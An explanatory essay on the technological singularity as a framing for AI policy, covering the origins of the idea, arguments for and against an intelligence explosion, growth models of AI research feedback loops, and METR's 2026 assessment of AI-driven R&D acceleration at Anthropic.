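# The Technological Singularity as a Framing for AI Policy, and Who Produces the Discourse

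## What the singularity is, and what it means to frame policy by it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point past which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. In most accounts of how this might happen, artificial intelligence (AI) becomes good at designing machines, the new machines design better ones, and human institutions cannot keep up. For decades the idea circulated mainly among mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists. Heads of AI companies now apply it to their own products. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", although he also described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

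A government that believed him would have reason to treat AI differently from earlier technologies. People disagree about whether it should, and about the standing of those who urge it to, since some critics think the singularity reflects the outlook of a narrow group. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing that the word "singularity" covers several claims, which came from different writers and can be true or false independently of each other.

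### The texts behind the idea

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's 1958 obituary of the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, had made a more specific prediction about machines in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him as predicting that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

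The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion is less certain than Good claimed, because it depends on an unstated premise that improvements would keep coming at a rising pace, when each may be harder to find than the last.

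Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He nonetheless opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints a passage in which Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction raised the matter.

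Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the singularity its name. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists his 1983 op-ed for the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left. He saw four routes: computers, large networks together with their users, close interfaces between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He reasoned that better minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still better minds on a shorter time scale. He called the result a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working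 at that point.

Vinge also described what he would expect to see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and society would be left with very powerful machines that never "wake up". He doubted that governments could prevent the singularity. He argued that advances in automation bring such great economic and military advantages that a law against them would only ensure that somebody else made them first.

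Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a much wider readership with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Drawing on long historical trends, Kurzweil argued that technology grows exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He expected growth to stay finite but look almost vertical to people without technological enhancement. He also expected humans to merge with their machines, and dated the singularity to 2045.

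Kurzweil and Vinge both quote von Neumann's remark to support their views. Kurzweil takes it to mean that progress is exponential, though the remark refers to acceleration without specifying that it is exponential. Vinge concedes that von Neumann was probably thinking of normal progress, but considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

### Three claims under one name

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term and sorts them into three main groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a horizon past which prediction fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had made the same division in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishing a modest core claim from a strong one for each.

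Accelerating change is Kurzweil's claim that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. The claim concerns technology in general and does not depend on machines that think.

The idea of the feedback loop comes from Good. Human intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that improves on human intelligence can be used to produce better technology. The strong version adds a threshold, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away until it reaches physical limits.

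Vinge describes the singularity as a horizon that limits what we can predict. Few would deny that a world with minds far better than ours would be strange, but the strong version of the claim holds that it would be absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, arguing that to know where it will move, you must play at its level. But a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict with some confidence who will win, and policymakers often need forecasts of that coarser kind. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the horizon early on, in an email discussion with Vinge about whether humans could understand their successors at all.

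The three core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky observed, but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, for example, assumes that no intelligence explosion will speed it up and that the world after superhuman AI can be forecast. The evidence therefore also has to be judged separately for each claim. A long record of smooth exponential progress in AI fits Kurzweil's claim but doesn't settle Good's.

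Writers still merge these meanings. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* ties "singularity" to the creation of AI that matches humans in all areas. Sandberg reports that some critics would rather drop the term, and that others dismiss it because they take it to mean infinite progress, which few if any of its proponents believe in. Altman's statement, which describes a single exponential with no tipping point, is a claim about accelerating change and could be true even without a closed loop of AI improving itself.

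### Where the loop can break

The feedback loop matters most for AI policy. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) divides it into a causal chain in which recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process, and the singularity is the hypothetical end state. The chain can break at any link, as the example of an imaginary company shows.

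Suppose the company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and experts dispute which systems would qualify. The company's systems could do AI research, but each copy needs so many chips that the company earns more by renting the chips to customers, so it leaves research to its human staff. It has AGI but has not automated AI research, which would require AI systems to take over the research and engineering that produce new AI systems.

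The cost of running the AI systems then falls, and the company hands its research over to them. They produce cheaper models and models with better voices, but none that is better at research than the model before it. Research is now automated, but there is no recursive self-improvement (RSI), the feedback loop in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor, which does the same.

Next, suppose that each new model does research twice as fast as its predecessor. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun, and whether progress accelerates depends on how much harder each step is than the one before. If every step takes the same amount of work and the first takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. A sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI is called an intelligence explosion. If every step takes twice as much work as the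 last, each takes 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate. If every step takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* draws a similar distinction for real AI development. It argues that the automation of software research will probably come first, but that better software alone may not make the feedback loop strong enough for an explosion. AI might then also need to improve chip technology, or even chip production, where building new factories causes the longest delays.

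An intelligence explosion can also end before it produces superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The imaginary company's models might improve very quickly for a year, then stall for lack of chips or data when they are only somewhat better than its best human researchers.

The singularity could also arrive without an explosion. In a model that Sandberg calls linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows by the same amount every year, Y(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. Machines start far below people, pass through the narrow human range and keep improving. The rate never changes, but observers would see a sudden jump because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. A government that waited for signs of acceleration would miss this case.

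Zhang and colleagues assess current systems using a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Weak recursive self-improvement (RSI) improves performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong RSI improves the ability to improve. They class virtually all current self-improving language models as weak and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached strong RSI. Their survey covers systems that modify their own prompts, memory, weights or code. A company whose staff and models jointly build the next model is using a different process, and the survey does not settle how strong the RSI is in that case.

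### One event, three descriptions

A framing is a way of describing an issue that selects which facts, causes and remedies count as relevant. Everything in it can be true. Suppose a frontier AI company, one of the few that train the most capable general models, reports that AI now writes most of its code, and nobody disputes the figure.

An economics ministry could describe this as a productivity gain. Its officials would ask how much more working software the company ships per employee, whether quality holds up, and why other firms lag. They might then propose help for small firms to adopt the tools, and competition rules that stop a few suppliers from keeping most of the benefit.

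To a trade union, the same report is about programmers' jobs. The union is concerned with hiring, pay, and what happens to the junior posts in which programmers learn their trade. It considers policies such as retraining, income support, notice before layoffs, and bargaining over how employers introduce the tools. The company's output per employee, which was central to the previous reading, matters at most as an argument about who should pay.

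Someone who sees the start of an intelligence explosion would ask whether the code goes into building the next model, and how much sooner that model arrives because of it. It may not arrive much sooner if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, because faster coding would then save little time. Policies that fit this view include a duty to report on the automation of AI research, independent inspectors inside the companies, and stronger protection against theft of the models. The view could also justify pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, and agreements with other countries so that a limit does not hand the lead to a rival. These measures would seem far out of proportion to someone who sees only a rise in productivity, while retraining workers would seem irrelevant to anyone who expects the explosion within two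 years.

As early as 1993, Vinge listed the automation of higher and higher-level jobs among the "symptoms" of an approaching singularity, whereas a labour economist would have treated it as the problem itself.

A government can hold all three descriptions at once, though they compete for staff, money and parliamentary time. Choosing the third does not settle what to do. Good wanted the machine built early, for the sake of human survival. Vinge thought prohibition futile and hoped at best to influence the initial conditions, while Kurzweil looked forward to people gaining power over their own fates. Their forecasts overlap much more than their advice, so a call to "plan for the singularity" is of little use unless the person making it also explains what governments should do and what they can expect of their rivals.

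### Four questions for judging the framing

Whether policymakers should adopt the framing depends on four questions, which call for different kinds of evidence.

- Is the event likely, and near enough to matter? A modest chance of an intelligence explosion within ten years could justify preparations that the same chance spread over a century would not. Growth models, measurements inside AI companies and expert forecasts all bear on this.
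- Does the framing point to useful decisions that other framings miss? If it only recommends what officials would do anyway about jobs or cyberattacks, it adds little. The strong horizon claim does badly here, since nobody can compare policies by results that nobody can foresee.
- Does it crowd out other concerns? Some critics hold that talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI does now. That is a claim about how attention and money move, and researchers can test it.
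- Do the people affected have a say in it? A forecast can be right even if only a handful of people believe it, so the narrowness of a group does not refute what the group predicts. Deciding which risks a society should run, and for whose benefit, is another matter, and expertise in AI gives nobody a special right to decide it.

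## Theoretical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Good assumed that better machines would go on designing better machines. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He wrote "AI" for machines as intelligent as people, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond the brightest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

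1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

A defeater is anything that stops capable systems from using their ability to build better ones. Chalmers had in mind disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention, so a government that successfully banned the work would not prove him wrong. He was also cautious about dates, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so an official could accept every premise and still see no reason to act this year.

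Chalmers supported the first premise by pointing out that blind evolution produced human intelligence and that engineers could in principle copy a working brain in a computer. He supported the second by arguing that people will probably reach AI by a method they can extend, and that extending it will produce AI+.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the machines will be about a thousand times more intelligent than the original designers after 73 generations. This assumes a scale of intelligence on which such percentages are meaningful. The process would take 73 years at one generation a year,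 or about six years at one a month.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad grants the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the growth that the other two require. He first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude, because the claim is extraordinary. Chalmers supported it with the single observation that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since people more intelligent than Turing may have been much worse at designing computers.

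Both criticisms seem right, but they leave the proportionality thesis unsupported without showing that it is false. To argue that it is false, Thorstad turns to the record of research in other fields.

He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they got fewer than one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even a mild version of this effect would weaken Chalmers's argument. If each generation's gain in the example above is nine-tenths of the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), the machines never get past about 2.7 times the starting level.

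Economists dispute how general the decline is. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that patents per unit of research input have risen on average, and that patenting shows no systematic decline after controlling for inputs. However, patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and their number could hold steady even if each represented a smaller advance.

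Thorstad's next two objections concern the words "soon after". The first is that bottlenecks limit acceleration. If a tenth of a process cannot speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest goes. The second is that hardware faces physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Defenders of the explosion can accept both points and still have much to worry about, because a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. A physical limit also offers little reassurance if it lies far above the human level, and nobody knows where it lies.

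His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. Transistors per chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale. Elo chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. If a program gains the same number of Elo points each year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor each year, so its progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in those odds. Thorstad can still fairly ask which scale people mean when they talk of machines a thousand times more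 intelligent than humans, and why a high score on that scale would bring great power.

He makes a similar complaint about Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the idea. Bostrom modelled a machine's rate of improvement as the effort applied to improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. In one scenario he assumed that resistance falls as intelligence rises, so that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom based the falling resistance on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, assuming that the effort behind it had stayed roughly constant, but the chip figures from Bloom and colleagues contradict that assumption.

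### A growth model with the loop in it

Much of this argument turns on two quantities: how far extra research effort speeds up progress, and how quickly progress makes further progress harder. Economists have a standard model that contains both. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let L be the amount of research labour. Software grows at the proportional rate

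(dS/dt)/S = c L^a S^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures the value of extra labour. At a = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and a is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, software can grow at a steady rate only if the workforce keeps growing. Growth is steady when a times the growth rate of the workforce equals b times the growth rate of software, so software grows a/b times as fast as the workforce. This ratio is the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate r from historical data before any of the research is automated.

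If AI supplies the labour, each doubling of software efficiency allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to S and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(a−b). Growth speeds up as software improves if r is above 1, because a is then larger than b, and slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose a = 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months. If r = 1.2, then b is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last (6 months, then 5.3, then 4.8). These times add up to 6/(1 − 0.89), or about 55 months, by which point software in the model has passed every finite level. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last (6 months, then 8.1, then 10.9).

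| Months after the loop closes | Software level, r = 0.7 | Software level, r = 1 | Software level, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 3.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 24 | 7.6 | 16 | 31 |
| 36 | 14 | 64 | about 590 |
| 48 | 22 | 256 | about 240,000 |

Ordinary measurement error could hide the differences between the three cases after a year, but by four years they lead to very different outcomes.

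The model also changes what Thorstad's best historical example shows. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Ideas did get harder to find, yet a loop in which every doubling of density also doubled the research workforce would have accelerated strongly. The calculation is crude, since chip companies also spent far more on plants and equipment over those years. But it shows that falling research productivity rules out an explosion only if it falls fast enough to cancel the growth in AI labour.

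Even a feedback loop that slows over time might be alarming at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens just after AI becomes able to do all the research. The chips that trained the system could then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, which might cut the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two. This one-time jump in speed would happen whatever the value of r. If the doubling time started at one month, software would improve roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year, even with r = 0.7.

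The jump could also be much smaller. If the first such systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects the computation needed to fall as efficiency improves, so the slow start would delay the jump more than prevent it.

### Why the model diverges and the world would not

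At r = 1.2, software in the equation reaches infinity after 55 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Such an equation can fit part of a process very well and fail later, as one did for world population. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to population growth and found that it reached infinity in 2026. Birth rates have since fallen, and the United Nations now expects population to plateau at around 11 billion.

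Ord's main objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in steps. A company designs a model, trains it, and uses it to work on the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. In the worked example, the 41st doubling would have to take less than two days and the 61st about four hours, but training a large model can take months.

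He proves that growth in steps reaches infinity in finite time only if both the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period and the gains add up without limit. If the *n*th step takes 1/*n* of a year, for example, the total time is infinite, so growth cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain per step. The same is true if generation times have any lower limit above zero.

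Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord sketches a sequence in which AI shortens the time between generations from human to machine timescales, and the growth rate climbs as that time falls. Once the time can't get any shorter, progress becomes a very fast exponential, and it later flattens as the systems approach some ceiling. The limits of silicon chips, a shortage of training data or the design of the first system might set that ceiling, and it might be well short of perfect reasoning.

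This makes an explosion hard to recognise from inside one. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a run to infinity, but the same pattern can continue for ever without a divergence. Whether the process diverges depends on the whole future course of the loop, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. Ord counts a strong feedback effect today as limited evidence for an explosion, and wants companies to report their generation times as well. (He uses the letter *r* for a different number, 1 + a − b, which would be about 1.17 in the example above. Both versions have their threshold at 1.)

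His result weakens the most literal claims about a singularity, but it weakens the case for concern much less. The difference between infinite growth and a thousandfold improvement in three years matters little in practice to a government.

### What r has been so far

The best-known estimates of r come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and Forethought's report relies on them. For image recognition, Epoch compared the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard with the growth in the number of researchers, and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. A preliminary analysis suggested that r for language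 models is at least as high as for image recognition.

Most of these numbers are above 1, and Forethought concludes that software progress probably outpaces the growth in effort behind it. That conclusion is reasonable, but the data are weak. The range for image recognition is wide enough to include both an intelligence explosion and progress that slows down. Measuring effort by the number of researchers ignores changes in their ability, and the number depends on who counts as working in the field. The image-recognition figure also measures the compute needed to train a system, while the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run AI systems that do research. Forethought acknowledges these problems and notes that r would eventually fall as software approached physical limits.

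The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated in 2026 that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. In the model, this means that b is above zero, which Forethought also assumes, but this alone doesn't settle whether b exceeds a.

A more serious weakness is that the estimates attribute the progress to researchers, although computing power for experiments was growing over the same years. If that growth contributed to the progress, the estimates of r are too high for a loop in which the number of chips stays fixed.

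### Whether scarce computing power stops the software loop

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, often many small ones before a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released product. Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and these experiments would compete for chips with the automated researchers themselves, which run on them too.

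Suppose r is 1.4 when staff and experimental computing power grow together, and each accounts for half of research effort. If AI labour then grows while the stock of chips stays fixed, only half of the effort is growing, and the effective r falls to 0.7. This is below the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion, so progress slows even though new ideas are no harder to find than before.

The real effect could be larger or smaller, depending on how well labour can replace experiments. If labour is a poor substitute, computing power becomes scarcer as the workforce grows, and millions of AI researchers wait for the same machines. The shortage matters less if researchers can choose experiments more carefully, stop failing runs early, or work out from theory what they would otherwise have had to test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) argues formally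 that an explosion requires labour and computing power to substitute for each other easily enough, and AI to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find.

They tried to measure the substitution from changes in the relative price of the two inputs. Writing with Cunningham and other colleagues, both now describe the findings as inconclusive. The data are poor, and nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. If small models show what will work in large ones, better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more and more useful experiments. Forethought hopes this will provide a workaround, since algorithmic progress has made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, the chips can run no more of them than before, however clever the researchers are.

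Companies could test how much extra staff and extra computing power each speed up research by randomly assigning teams to receive one or the other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Another objection concerns the quality of AI labour rather than the supply of chips. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, gathers results showing that models get worse when they train on their own output without any outside signal. It also argues that current systems lack research taste, the ability to pick problems worth working on. If people still have to supply that taste, they become the bottleneck. The survey adds that none of these results limits what AI can do under human direction, so a company could still speed up its research a great deal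 without fully automating it.

### The two loops through chips

If a lack of computing power does hold software back, AI might be able to supply more of it. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips or better ways of making them, and those chips then run more AI researchers. Some of this work is software, and a better chip layout that an existing factory can print could pay off fairly soon. A new manufacturing method takes much longer. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades, compared with months for a better way of training models and seconds for a change to the software wrapped around a model.

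In the chip-production loop, AI and robots would build more factories, along with the machines and power plants to run them, and so add chips of any given design. This loop has the most room to grow because it does not depend on getting more from fixed resources, but it also has the longest delays. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect physical work of this kind to dampen self-improvement, and say that researchers understand the dynamics poorly.

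Money links the feedback loops even before robots do any of the building. Better models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for the chips and data needed to make better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual companies, even though AI has so far had little measured effect on the whole economy.

Feedback loops that would each die out alone can accelerate together. In a simplified version of the model, this happens when the strengths of the channels add up to more than 1. A software channel of 0.6 and a money channel of 0.5 would each slow down alone, but they total 1.1 and so accelerate when combined. Chip deliveries and construction would still partly set the pace of the combined process, giving people more time to notice it than if software alone were driving the acceleration.

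### An attempt to measure the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues also try to quantify the current software loop. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in human staff or training chips. Two of the authors work at METR, an AI-evaluation organisation that explains in a published note that it wants to forecast how capable future systems will be (METR, 2026).

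Their test multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

- The return to research is how fast software efficiency grows compared with research effort. They take both as tripling every year, which gives 1.
- The second quantity is how strongly capabilities respond to better software. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and get about 6.5 after converting the index to a suitable scale.
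- The third is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. This is the hardest to measure, so they work out how large it would have to be.

With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The economists estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That is about three-fifths of what the loop needs. They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration at present, but add that the 9% seems to be rising.

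The conclusion is sensitive to the assumed growth rate of software efficiency. The paper lists estimates from 2.5-fold a year for the basic training of the largest models to tenfold a year for all software improvements together. Putting the tenfold figure into the same formula raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the current 9%. The 2.5-fold figure raises the threshold to about 18%.

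Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting that growth would lower the estimated return to research and again raise the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but the size of the effect depends on how much companies spend on each input, which they do not publish. The verdict of "not yet" is therefore a best guess that better data could overturn in either direction.

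A loop above the threshold might not stay there. AI probably helps most with improvements that are quick to check, such as making a program run faster, and some of these leave little room for further gains. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed. Once the easy improvements are made, the slower ones limit progress, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common complaint that AI research agents take only the low-hanging fruit, and compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A company could get a large boost from a new agent and then find that the remaining improvements are the ones its human staff were already struggling to make.

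An acceleration could also be confined to AI research. The loop needs only the narrow skills that improve AI software, and these may advance much faster than the broad skills that hospitals, courts and building firms need, for which good training data is scarce and results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues show that software efficiency can then accelerate while economic output does not. Narrow progress might later spill over into other work, but their equations do not determine when.

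## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The growth models require an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which outsiders can hardly observe. In July 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated this from engineers' reports and concluded that AI was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration. A few weeks later Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025.

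### How METR studied Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some obstacle would soon end it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

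Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for its internal models, along with figures on training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. It also provided surveys in which teams judged how much AI helped them, and METR interviewed about 15 key staff. The agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share.

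The internal scores matter because a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data covered three recent unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

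### What it found

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It makes sense that this range is wider than the statistical interval, which covers only noise in the scores and not doubt about whether the index is a good measure.

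METR had not expected this result. It had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research gets harder and progress has depended on ever more computing power, so some other input would have had to grow a great deal. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up. Most of the project's staff now accept the doubling, though they still disagree among themselves.

Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have causes other than AI. Anthropic might have hired well, found one unusually good idea or fixed an old weakness. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Applied to the 1.9 figure, this guess implies that AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its old level. That is a large effect, but the 80% is a judgement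 that METR considers substantially uncertain.

People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assistance, and little from work AI does entirely by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

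### How firm the doubling is

Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices in the analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less trustworthy. The public data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

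The index also favours tasks whose answers a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. One such task is choosing a research direction, the part of research where people would be hardest to replace.

Comparing slopes also assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. If points near the top are easier to gain, the index can show an acceleration that another scale would not. Ord raised this problem about chess ratings.

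Some errors would instead make the 1.9 figure too low. METR notes that the AECI has at times risen more slowly than the real-world effects of models, and that some growth rates seem to have increased again recently.

Anthropic's estimates had been rising before METR published. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September. The one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reached a higher figure because it added data from models that Anthropic had not yet released. All three numbers lie inside METR's interval, so the sequence is weak evidence that the speed-up itself is growing.

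### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up employees does not speed up the company by the same factor.

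Both numbers could be right. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and did not speed up the other 45%, all the work together would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. The company would then move only twice as fast, even though most of its staff felt that AI had transformed their work. The same gap would appear if staff overestimated how much AI helped them.

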